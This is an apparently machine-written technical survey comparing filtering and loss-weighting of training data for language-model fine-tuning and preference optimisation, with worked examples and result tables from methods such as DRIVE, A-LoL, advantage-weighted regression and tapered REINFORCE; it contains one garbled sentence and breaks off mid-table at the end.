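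Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems. Ordinary SFT scored 76.9% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, and averaged 49.5% on three general tests. DRIVE scored 77.0% on GSM8K and averaged 57.5% on the general tests. This raised the overall score, the mean of the two figures, from 63.2 to 67.3.

They then shuffled the scores among the examples and trained again. The overall score fell to 65.1, and reversing the ranking cut it to 60.2. The scores therefore mattered, but the model with shuffled scores still beat ordinary SFT by 1.9 points, nearly half of DRIVE's gain. A developer who compared DRIVE only with unweighted training would credit the scores with about twice their real effect. (The shuffled and reversed results come from one run each.)

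In another test, removing the term that keeps DRIVE's weights close to uniform lowered the overall score to 62.3, below ordinary SFT. Weights that are too uneven can therefore be worse than no weighting.

These language-model experiments measured forgetting, not resistance to bad labels. Late in training, DRIVE favours high-loss examples, which may include mislabelled ones, so the developer should remove errors first, as with TailSFT.

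### Learning the weights

A developer can also learn the weight map from data. This requires a trusted validation set, for example a few hundred preference pairs whose labels careful people have checked. Each round has four steps:

1. **Inner update.** Take a trial training step on a batch, using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial model's loss on the trusted set.
3. **Outer update.** Change the weights in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
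4. Undo the trial step and take a real one with the new weights.

Step 3 raises an example's weight if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the trusted loss, because learning from the example then also improves the model on the trusted set. It lowers the weight if the two gradients point in opposite directions.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) applies this method to DPO. A small network computes each pair's weight as σ(a × gap + b). The gap is the quantity inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, and it is positive when the model being trained ranks the two responses as the label does. The network computes a and b from the gap and the corresponding sum for the two responses. It therefore learns a soft cut-off and its steepness.

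Computing the outer update exactly takes a lot of memory, so Qu and colleagues approximate it. Every ten training steps, they move the model's parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the outer loss and record how much each training example's loss changes.

Their method needs no trusted set. They translate prompts into Chinese and back into English to reword them, leaving the responses unchanged. If the model gives one response at least a 60% chance of being better under the original prompt, they provisionally label it the better one. The outer loss measures how well the model's preference under the reworded prompt matches this label. The method therefore learns to give more weight to examples that make the model's preferences consistent across the two wordings.

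Consistent preferences can still be wrong. A model that always prefers the longer response will prefer it under both prompts. When Qu and colleagues tested a model trained on the original Anthropic-HH labels, it kept its preference after rewording on 97% of the pairs that passed the 60% threshold, but it agreed with the human label on only 76% of them.

For the main experiment, they flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch (one pass through the data). The datasets were Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with summaries. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. The win-score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means the model did as well as DPO. The table also gives the flipped pairs' share of the total weight, calculated from the average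 weights.

| Dataset and share flipped | Flipped pairs' share of weight | Learned, no trusted set | Learned, trusted set | Fixed weight σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 10% | 1.476 | 1.414 | 1.443 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 20% | 1.526 | 1.524 | 1.530 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 33% | 1.495 | 1.529 | 1.365 |
| Anthropic-HH, 20% | 15% | 1.449 | 1.410 | 1.450 |
| Anthropic-HH, 30% | 24% | 1.608 | 1.590 | 1.494 |
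| Anthropic-HH, 40% | 39% | 1.240 | 1.229 | 1.200 |

All three kinds of weight beat DPO in every row. The method without a trusted set did better than the one with a trusted set in five of six rows, though often by very little. The trusted sets held only 256 or 512 pairs, and language models rather than people had corrected their labels. The fixed map, which needs no outer update, was about as good in two rows, but learning the map made a clear difference on TL;DR at 40% and Anthropic-HH at 30%.

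With 40% of Anthropic-HH labels flipped, the learned weights barely separated correct labels from flipped ones, so most of the gain there probably came from something else. Random flips are also easier to handle than a consistent bias, because a model that has learned the bias gives the biased labels a high weight.

Weights that depend on the current model can reinforce their own errors. *PriFT* (2026), which weights individual tokens (words or parts of words), found that such weights drift rapidly, mostly at the beginning of fine-tuning. Freezing the model that supplies the weights helps only if that model is still close to the original. Fine-tuning it on as few as 2,000 examples made the weights it supplied substantially worse. This is a reason to be careful with a warm-up phase of ordinary training when the weights come from the current model, because the warm-up changes the model before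 weighting begins. Liang and colleagues describe such a phase in the DataFlex software.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

The main technical objection to weighting is that its effect may not last. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network for 1,000 epochs on 10,000 images to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The class weights changed the predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared with enough training. Models trained with different class weights ended up agreeing on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

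The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. In the image experiments, L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident. The loss on an example then shrinks roughly as exp(−m), where m is the margin by which the network gets it right. Multiplying this by a weight w gives

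w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. This is a big change when margins are around 1 and a trivial one when they are in the hundreds. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate training, whatever their weights. For linear models, they proved that weights affect how fast training approaches its final decision boundary but not where the boundary lies. They also argue that learned weights eventually lose their influence in the same way.

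This holds only if the model can fit all the data. In SFT, the model would have to give almost all the probability to every training response, which it can't do if one prompt has two different responses. If their weights are 3 and 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, however long training lasts.

Conflicting preference labels work the same way. Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A and the developer keeps all four labels. DPO then pushes the model towards a 75% preference for A, and halving the weight of the dissenting label raises that target to 86%. Merging the four labels into a single majority label removes the conflict, and the effect of the pair's weight can then fade.

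Fading should matter most when a large model trains for many epochs on a small dataset with one response or label per prompt. It should matter little when the developer trains for only one epoch or stops before the model has memorized the data. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) describes another remedy, a loss that falls more slowly than an exponential as the margin grows. With such a loss, weights still affect a model that fits every training example.

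Recent language-model results are encouraging but indirect. When Afzali and colleagues trained for five epochs, the choice of weight map still changed the average result by up to 4.3 points. They used weight decay, which works much like L2 regularization, whereas Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT without it. DRIVE's shuffling test shows that its weights still mattered at the end of training. Neither experiment shows whether the effect of weighting would shrink with more epochs.

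A developer can check this by training one model with the weights and one without, saving each after every epoch, and comparing their losses on the low-weight examples. If the losses converge, the weights are losing their effect, a problem filtering doesn't have, and training should stop earlier.

### Why a small weight is not zero

Low-weight examples can also do harm long before any fading. If a spammer submits the same bad response 200 times and each copy gets a weight of 0.05, the copies have as much total weight as ten good examples at full weight. Training on an example for twenty epochs at a weight of 0.05 likewise adds up to about one epoch at full weight. Removing duplicates before computing the weights solves the first problem but not the second.

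An example's influence also depends on the size of its gradient. DPO scales each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(gap), which can offset a small weight. Suppose the model ranks two pairs correctly and with equal confidence, but one is mislabeled, so the correctly labeled pair has a gap of 3 and the mislabeled pair has a gap of −3. Their factors are then 0.047 and 0.953. Even if the developer gives the mislabeled pair a weight of 0.1 and the other a weight of 1, the mislabeled pair has about twice the effect (0.095 against 0.047), other things being equal.

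The flipped pairs in Qu and colleagues' experiment kept average weights between 0.33 and 0.50, so they still trained the model towards the wrong responses. A developer who has confirmed that an example is wrong should therefore delete it or set its weight to zero, and use small positive weights only for examples whose quality is in doubt.

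## Weighting by advantage with offline reinforcement learning

Developers choose the weight maps in the last section by hand or learn them from data. Reinforcement learning gives reasons to use the exponential map and to subtract the expected reward before applying it. The same mathematics also clarifies the objective of threshold filtering.

### Where exponential weights come from

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so a developer wants high rewards without straying far from the data. For a single prompt, let μ(y) be the frequency of response y in the data and p(y) the probability that the model gives it. The goal is to maximize the average, over the model's own responses, of

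reward(y) − β × log( p(y) / μ(y) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model matches the data and grows as the two separate. The temperature β sets the price of separation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model and

p*(y) = μ(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model therefore matches p*, the data distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β).

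The developer has no responses drawn from p*, but can give each response in the data a weight of exp(reward/β)/Z, which has the same effect on the SFT loss. Robotics researchers call this reward-weighted regression. (Some papers use the same name for weights equal to the reward itself.)

With a threshold filter, the target is instead the data distribution restricted to responses that pass. The table compares the two targets for a prompt with three possible responses, using a threshold of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.2.

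| Response | Reward | Share of the data | Share after filtering | Share under p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| B | 0.6 | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| C | 0.8 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Average reward | | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from the data | | 0 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Filtering leaves B more likely than C, as in the data, because it treats all passing responses alike. Exponential weighting makes C more likely than B, and it gives a slightly higher average reward while staying closer to the data. If the rewards are correct, no other distribution has a higher average reward at the same KL divergence. If the scorer can tell good responses from bad ones but can't rank the good ones, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 is noise and should be ignored, as it is in filtering. Filtering is the limit of exponential weighting as the temperature approaches zero, when the reward is 1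 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

### What subtracting the expected reward changes

Each prompt has its own normalizing constant Z, and most prompts have too few responses in the data to estimate it. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) leaves Z out of the training loss and replaces the reward with the advantage, so the weight becomes exp(advantage/β).

This subtracts the same amount from the reward of every response to a given prompt, so the ratios between those responses' weights stay the same, but the balance between prompts changes. In the next table, the responses to an easy prompt earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, those to a hard prompt earn 0.4 and 0.2, and the temperature is again 0.2.

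| Response | Reward | Share with exp(reward/0.2) | Advantage | Share with exp(advantage/0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 0.9 | 68% | 0.1 | 37% |
| Easy prompt, worse | 0.7 | 25% | −0.1 | 13% |
| Hard prompt, better | 0.4 | 6% | 0.1 | 37% |
| Hard prompt, worse | 0.2 | 2% | −0.1 | 13% |

With either kind of weight, the better response to each prompt gets 2.7 times the weight of the worse one. But reward weights put over 90% of the training signal on the easy prompt, while advantage weights split it equally between the two prompts. Filtering by reward also favors the easy prompt. A cut-off at a reward of 0.5 keeps both responses to the easy prompt and neither response to the hard one, whereas a cut-off at zero advantage keeps the better response to each.

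Subtracting the expected reward is only a rough substitute for dividing by Z, because prompts whose rewards vary more still get more weight. At a temperature of 0.2, a prompt with advantages of 0.4 and −0.4 gets 3.3 times the total weight of a prompt with advantages of 0.1 and −0.1.

Peng and colleagues tested advantage weights on simulated robots and a lunar lander. Their method beat reward-weighted regression on all six standard tasks. On a one-legged hopper, for example, its average return was 3,405, compared with 605 for reward-weighted regression. The method also reused old data and estimated returns differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to subtracting the expected return, but removing that subtraction alone noticeably hurt performance. When trained on fixed datasets, as a developer with a set of rated responses would do, the method matched or beat the controllers that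 had produced the data.

They used a temperature of 0.05 and capped the weights at 20. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap, while an advantage of −0.15 gives a weight of 0.05. Using these settings for a language model will therefore come close to filtering the data, with a gradual cutoff.

### How A-LoL works

Advantage-weighted regression belongs to a family of methods, which *Critic Regularized Regression* surveys briefly, that use advantages to decide which recorded actions to imitate. Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), which Baheti and colleagues designed for language models, treats a whole response as one action and works as follows:

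1. Train a reference model on the dataset with ordinary SFT, then freeze it.
2. Let the reference model answer some held-out prompts, score its answers, and train a small network to predict the score from the prompt alone. The prediction is the value estimate, or expected reward.
3. Subtract the value estimate from the reward of every training response, and delete the responses with a negative advantage.
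4. Make a copy of the reference model to train, and draw training examples with probability proportional to their advantage (priority sampling).
5. For each example, divide its probability under the copy by its probability under the reference model. Clip this importance ratio to the range from 0.1 to 1.9.
6. Multiply the example's gradient by its advantage and its clipped ratio, update the copy, and continue until the reward on validation prompts stops rising.

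Step 3 filters the responses and step 6 weights them, which together avoid the sudden jump in weight that an ordinary cut-off creates. A response with an advantage of −0.01 gets no weight, and one with an advantage of 0.01 gets almost none.

A response with a high advantage comes up more often in step 4 and has a larger effect each time in step 6, so its total influence is proportional to the square of its advantage. In the earlier five-response example, counting the advantage twice changes the shares of responses B, C and D from 33%, 17% and 50% to 29%, 7% and 64%, before the importance ratio is applied. The effective sample size falls from 2.57 to 2.0. A developer who wants gentler weights can drop either the priority sampling in step 4 or the multiplication in step 6.

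The developer wants the trained model's own responses to earn high rewards, but the data resemble the reference model's responses. The importance ratio corrects for this mismatch by giving more weight to responses that have become more likely since training began. Unfortunately, the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 40 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the ratio is about 45.

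Clipping the ratio is essential. When Baheti and colleagues left it out, the loss soon stopped being a valid number. Even with clipping, the whole-response ratio carried little information, because 66% of the ratios were above the upper limit of 1.9 and 23% were below the lower limit of 0.1, so most responses received one of just two weights. In a variant that calculates and clips a separate ratio for each token, only 24% of the ratios fell outside the range.

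### What A-LoL achieved

Baheti and colleagues ran their main experiment on 143,000 training conversations from the helpful-and-harmless data (Anthropic-HH), using LLaMA-7B, a model now several generations old. A-LoL used only the responses that annotators preferred, and dropped about 33% of those because their advantage was negative. Fitting the value estimate on 280 prompts took about ten minutes. Calculating the advantages took four hours, but training on fewer responses saved enough time that the whole process was faster than ordinary SFT.

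The table shows the average reward on test prompts over three training runs. A larger reward model than the one used in training supplied the scores.

| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Reward weights | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| Reward weights and importance ratio | 55.1 | 38.6 |
| A-LoL without a ratio | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with per-token ratios | 57.6 | 40.1 |
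| A-LoL with a KL penalty instead of a ratio | 57.9 | 44.0 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

Without a ratio, switching from rewards to advantages added 1.6 points, and including the whole-response ratio added another 0.9. The switch to advantages makes two changes at once: it subtracts a baseline from the reward and deletes cases with a negative advantage. None of the methods deletes those cases and then weights the rest equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights add anything to the filter.

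DPO scored highest, but its lead was smaller than the variation between its runs, and its answers were about 50% longer than A-LoL's. Human judges also compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. On safety, the per-token variant of A-LoL won 63.3% of the time and DPO won 53.5%, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 comparisons. Standard A-LoL won 46.7%.

The 50 deleted responses with the lowest advantages give some support to the filter. Of these, 26 were unsafe, two contained inappropriate opinions, and the other 22 were also not of high quality. But they are the most extreme of about 46,000 deletions, and the doubtful cases have advantages close to zero.

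The Reddit experiment is a more striking test of resistance to poor data. The per-token variant reached a reward of 3.28 out of 5 when trained on upvoted replies, of which it dropped 36%, and 3.18 when trained on downvoted replies, of which it dropped 48%. Ordinary SFT on the upvoted replies reached 2.95. Most of the difference between the variant's two scores came from one component of the reward, which predicts how well a reply would do on Reddit.

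But the five automatic measures that scored this test were the same ones A-LoL used as rewards in training. The result shows that A-LoL can find replies in bad data that score well on those measures, and that a model can learn from them. The test didn't measure whether people would like the replies, and a flaw in one of the measures would raise both the training weights and the test score.

### Weights from the model's own probabilities

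Newer methods emphasize the model's probabilities more than scores. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from filtered SFT, which is equivalent to reward-weighted training where a response earns 1 if it passes the filter and 0 otherwise. A developer cares about the probability that the model's response passes, which equals the importance ratio averaged over the unfiltered data, with failing responses counted as zero.

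Filtered SFT maximizes a lower bound on the probability of passing, because it replaces each ratio x with 1 + log x. The two are equal when x is 1, at the start of training. When x is 4, 1 + log x is about 2.4, and when x is 20, it is about 4. The SFT loss therefore tracks the probability of passing less closely as the model moves further from its starting point.

Importance-weighted SFT narrows this gap by multiplying the loss of each passing response by q/p₀, where p₀ is the response's probability under the reference model and q is a probability that the developer chooses. Setting q to the current model's probability gives the tightest bound but can make the weights very uneven, so the developer clips them or keeps q closer to the reference model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used clipping limits of 0.2 and 1.8, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ties q to the base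 model for stability. Qin and Springenberg reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, better than standard SFT on the same data.

They also describe a way to use graded scores without changing the training program. The developer filters the data at several cut-offs and combines the resulting datasets, keeping the duplicates. With cut-offs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, a response that scores 0.95 appears three times and one that scores 0.4 appears once.

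TailSFT, the changing filter of Malladi and colleagues, drops the examples with the largest importance ratios (apart from any adjustment for length), whereas importance-weighted SFT gives those examples the most weight. The aims also differ, as Qin and Springenberg want a single answer to be right more often, while TailSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning. If the model starts to learn an error that has passed the filter, importance weighting makes it learn the error faster.

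Dynamic Fine-Tuning uses no scores. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Generalization of SFT* that the SFT gradient for a token is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. Dividing by 0.01 makes an update 100 times larger, so tokens to which the model assigns low probability can dominate training. Dynamic Fine-Tuning cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability.

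The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. Average accuracy on five tests was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Weighting by the probability of the whole response gave 15.8%, because these probabilities are so small that the model learned almost nothing.

In another experiment, the same model generated four answers to each question, and only the correct ones were kept, about 140,000 in all. Training on these answers with equal weight gave an average accuracy of 24.0%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each token, gave 35.4%. Weighting tokens can therefore improve accuracy substantially even after filtering, at least for a small model in a subject that its earlier training emphasized.

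Dynamic Fine-Tuning works badly when the model has to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. For alignment, this suggests that the method would struggle to teach behaviour that the model rarely shows. It would also do little against a bad habit in the data that the model already has, such as flattering the user, because the model already assigns those tokens high probability. *InfoSFT* (2026) instead concentrates on tokens of medium confidence.

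### Learning from responses that failed

Filtering, A-LoL and importance-weighted SFT all discard responses that score badly. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning rule, instead trains the model to avoid those responses by giving a good response a weight of 1 and a bad one a weight of −1.

Giving bad responses negative weights goes wrong on a fixed dataset. The loss on a good response can't fall below zero, which it reaches at a probability of 100%, but the loss on a bad response has no lower limit. Reducing a bad response's probability from 1% to 0.01% improves the objective by 4.6, and so does reducing it again to 0.0001%. The model can keep improving its objective by making bad responses less likely, until the updates damage the rest of what it has learned. This is mostly not a problem when a model trains on its own fresh responses, because it rarely generates responses that have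 become unlikely, whereas a fixed dataset keeps supplying them.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) solves this by treating good and bad responses differently. Good responses get the ordinary SFT update, while bad ones get a negative weight equal in size to their importance ratio, capped at 1. Once a bad response is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, its weight is 1% of what it was.

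They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own solutions to school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were malformed. Training only on correct solutions was stable but produced a clearly less accurate model than the tapered method did.

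They also proved that the objective has no upper limit if the weight on bad responses can't shrink to zero. A-LoL's clipping keeps every ratio at 0.1 or more, so it avoids this problem only because it first deletes examples with negative advantage. A developer who restores those examples would also need to remove the lower limit on the ratio.

Negative examples also change the role of the expected reward. If a developer subtracts a baseline c from rewards of 1 and −1, each correct answer has a weight of 1 − c and each wrong answer has a weight of 1 + c. A baseline of −1 gives wrong answers no weight, which is filtering. Subtracting the average reward gives correct and wrong answers half of the total weight each, however many there are of each. Le Roux and colleagues got the best accuracy when correct answers had 10–20% of the total weight. In a dataset where half the answers are correct,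 a baseline of 0.6 gives the correct ones 20% of the weight.

I wouldn't be safe to carry that figure over to human ratings.

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, so few of these labels were wrong. Human ratings contain many more errors, and those errors do more harm with this method than with filtering. If a good response is wrongly labelled bad, a filter only discards it, but this method trains the model to avoid it. With noisy ratings, a developer should start with good responses alone and add bad ones only after trusted people have confirmed that a sample of them are bad.

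### What to check before trusting the weights

A poor value estimate for a prompt distorts the weights of all its responses. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, exponential weights rise by a factor of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.2, and by 7.4 at a temperature of 0.05. Bad responses may also get positive advantages and pass a filter that cuts at zero. To test the estimates, a developer can generate 16 answers to each of 100 new prompts and compare each prompt's average reward with its predicted value. If the predictions are no more accurate than the overall average reward, they aren't separating easy prompts from hard ones, and a cut at zero advantage is little more than a cut at the average reward.

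Averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt avoids the extra network but adds its own noise. If rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.1 with four responses and 0.05 with 16.

A response's advantage also depends on how good the reference model is, because A-LoL's value estimate predicts that model's reward. On the helpful-and-harmless test set, the reference model's responses had an average reward of 44.7, while the responses that annotators had rejected averaged 45.4. A typical rejected response would therefore have had a slightly positive advantage. A developer with a weak reference model should consider a cut-off above zero.

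Exploding ratios are easier to detect, because the developer can log the gradient size and the share of ratios that hit each clipping limit. If most ratios are at a limit, as in A-LoL, it makes sense to switch to per-token ratios or stop using ratios. Le Roux and colleagues saw gradients grow steadily when they left ratios uncapped. In a test with 60% wrong answers and very loose limits on gradient size, the model trained with uncapped ratios produced malformed solutions 31% of the time, up from 12% before training.

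Errors in the reward are the hardest problem, because exponential weights favour responses whose scores are too high. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the scorer adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, both normally distributed. At a temperature of 0.2, the weighted average score is 0.25 above the unweighted average, but 0.05 of that is error. Halving the temperature doubles both numbers and cuts the effective sample size from 29% of the data to under 1%.

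Subtracting the expected reward removes an error only if it affects all responses to a prompt equally. If the reward model overrates long answers, longer answers to a prompt still get advantages that are too high. A developer can check for this bias by seeing whether the weights rise with length, and by asking trusted people to rate a sample of the most heavily weighted responses without seeing their scores.

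## Choosing between the rules from direct comparisons

Few researchers have compared filtering and weighting on the same scored data, and their results conflict. One reason is that the experiments usually changed something besides the rule. Often the filter discarded a large share of the data while the weights stayed close to 1, so the experiment in effect compared strong selection with weak selection. Experiments from before 2025 are historical background here because they used simulated robots or language models that are now small or old.

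### Two recent comparisons

Weighting did better than filtering in the newest comparison. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 155,577 preference pairs from Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. They wanted the models to predict preferences in science, maths and coding, and used 6,796 trusted pairs from those subjects to guide the filtering and weighting. Three filtering methods estimated how much training on each Arena pair would improve performance on the trusted pairs, and kept the pairs with the highest estimates. The weighting method kept every pair and learned its weight by calculating how changing that weight would affect the loss on the trusted pairs over a long stretch of training.

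On separate test pairs, the weighted model reached a loss of 0.578. The best filter, called TRAK, reached 0.619, and ordinary training about 0.68. (A model that gives every response a 50% chance of winning has a loss of 0.693, so ordinary training had taught almost nothing about these subjects.)

All the methods used the same data and the same 100 pairs for tuning, but the weights came from a scorer that estimates each pair's usefulness more accurately and takes more computation. The gap of 0.041 therefore combines the benefit of soft weights with the benefit of better scores. To separate the two, a developer could keep the pairs with the highest learned weights, train on them equally, and see how much of the gain remains. Most of it could remain, since Driss and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method, which chooses a subset of fixed size by setting every weight to 0 or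 1, still beats fine-tuning on the trusted data.

Learning the weights also takes a lot of compute. In a test on 30,000 pairs, the method gave the best loss for the compute it used only after at least four complete training runs. Looking one training step ahead takes less compute but did significantly worse, and the researchers suggest this may explain some earlier negative results for learned weights.

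*Filter-then-Weight* combines the two rules while keeping the scorer fixed. Each training step starts with four times as many candidates as it can use. The first stage compares their gradients with the gradient of a small trusted set. It picks the best match, then keeps adding the candidate that best supplies what is still missing until the batch is full. This keeps near-copies from filling the batch. The second stage gives the chosen examples non-negative weights so that their combined gradient comes as close as possible to the trusted one. The whole run may use only 5% of a corpus of about 270,000 instructions and responses.

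The competing methods were three that only filter (TracIn, LESS and GREATS) and GRAD-MATCH, which recalculates the weights every time it adds an example. With Llama-3.2-1B on TyDiQA, a test of question answering in 11 languages, all of them beat training on the full corpus, but GRAD-MATCH did worse than the pure filters. The next table gives F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, and their standard deviations across seeds. Most of the variants adjust gradients for the Adam optimizer's rescaling, and two use raw gradients.

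| Variant | Best checkpoint | End of the 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 47.2 ± 2.6 | 46.9 ± 0.9 |
| Filter on individual scores, then weight | 48.7 ± 1.9 | 45.1 ± 1.2 |
| Full method | 48.9 ± 1.7 | 48.7 ± 2.7 |
| Raw gradients, filter only | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 47.0 ± 1.4 |
| Raw gradients, filter then weight | 46.4 ± 6.1 | 45.7 ± 5.3 |

The paper attributes the difference between the first and third rows to the weighting stage. That difference is smaller than the spread across the full method's runs. A change in the filter may also have contributed, because the first row's scores are identical to those of LESS, which ranks examples one at a time. If these are the same runs, the full method changed the filter as well as adding weights. Adding weights to a filter that ranks examples individually raised the best score and lowered the final one. With raw gradients, adding weights lowered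 both scores and made the results much less stable.

The experiment therefore supports removing redundant examples more clearly than it supports weighting the rest. It also tested relevance to a target, without corrupting any labels.

### History: filtering, weighting and labelling text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. An automatic scorer for each task rated the training text and, later, the models' output.

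Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen 3.32 billion tokens. The two weighting methods used exponential weights, one based on the reward of each sentence or line and the other on its advantage. A fourth method, conditional training, kept all the data and put one marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and another before the rest. The model learned what both kinds of text look like, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker.

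Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and preserving capability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was best or second best at avoiding unwanted text on every task, but it reduced capability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Reward and advantage weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and also lowered capability.

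The capability measure was how far the model's output distribution lay from that of GPT-3 (or, for code, a related model), and Korbak and colleagues point out that it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. A filter that removes documents full of names will move a model away from GPT-3 even if the model is no less able. Other tests were kinder to filtering. It was the only method using feedback that matched ordinary training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when the model had 100 attempts at each. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it lost about a point:

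| Method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | GLUE, personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Reward weights | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage weights | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Weighting may have looked so bad on toxicity because its models got fewer updates. Every method was tuned over the same learning rates and batch sizes, but the batch size chosen for the two kinds of weighting was 16 times larger. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, those models got one sixteenth as many updates. On personal information, where every method used a batch size of 64, the weighted models did about as well as the others.

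The weights also varied too little to have much effect. Toxicity rewards ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible still had 37% of the weight of a harmless one. With weights in that range, the effective sample size can't fall below 79% of the data. For personal information, the reward was minus the number of items per character, and β for reward weighting was 10, so a sentence with one name in 100 characters got a weight of 0.999. This was effectively ordinary training, so the result is very little evidence against properly tuned weights.

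In a separate set of runs, closer to fine-tuning, the researchers trained models in the ordinary way for 50% or 90% of their training and used each feedback method for the rest. None of these runs did better than conditional training from the start. On personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. Even the shortest feedback phase used about 300 million tokens, far more than most fine-tuning does. Introducing the two new markers also made the model noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. A dataset of 100,000 responses of 300 tokens each has only 30 million tokens, so a developer who wants to fine-tune this way should write the label in ordinary words instead of adding new markers.

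Hu and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by writing each response's reward in the prompt as a number. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, they tried filtering, reward weighting and this form of conditional training on the same 100,000 examples, with the same reward model, learning rate and batch size. They also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new responses during training. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and people ranked the answers.

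| Method | GPT-4 rating | Human ranking | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 6.45 | 4th | |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 3rd | 27.5 |
| Reward weights | 5.62 | 5th | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | joint 1st | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | joint 1st | 730 |

Conditional training matched PPO with about 9% of the compute. Asked about time management, the same model gave practical advice when the prompt specified a reward of 5, and a muddled request for Python code when it specified −5. The model can still behave badly, so anyone who can edit the prompt can make it do so.

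Reward weighting made the model worse than its starting point. The temperature of 5 left the weights nearly equal, and part of the data came from the preference pairs used to train the reward model, which include rejected responses, so the method may have taught the model to reproduce mediocre answers. When asked whether society should put job creation or technological progress first, the model replied only "Technological progress". The human judges rated richness, clarity and friendliness but not truth, so short answers were bound to lose. Filtering used fewer training examples and less than half the computing time. The experiment did not include a sweep over thresholds or temperatures, so it compares two arbitrary settings.

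Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) studied noisy rewards in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 4 million Reddit comments. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) trains a second network to predict the future reward of each possible next token, then uses those predictions to raise or lower the token's probability while the model writes. It doesn't weight the training loss. The filter kept only comments with the best label for training. A toxicity score of 0 means no comments were toxic, and an upvote score of 10 means a separate model predicted a positive vote for every comment.

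| Method | Toxicity | Upvotes, trained on real votes | Upvotes, trained on predicted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
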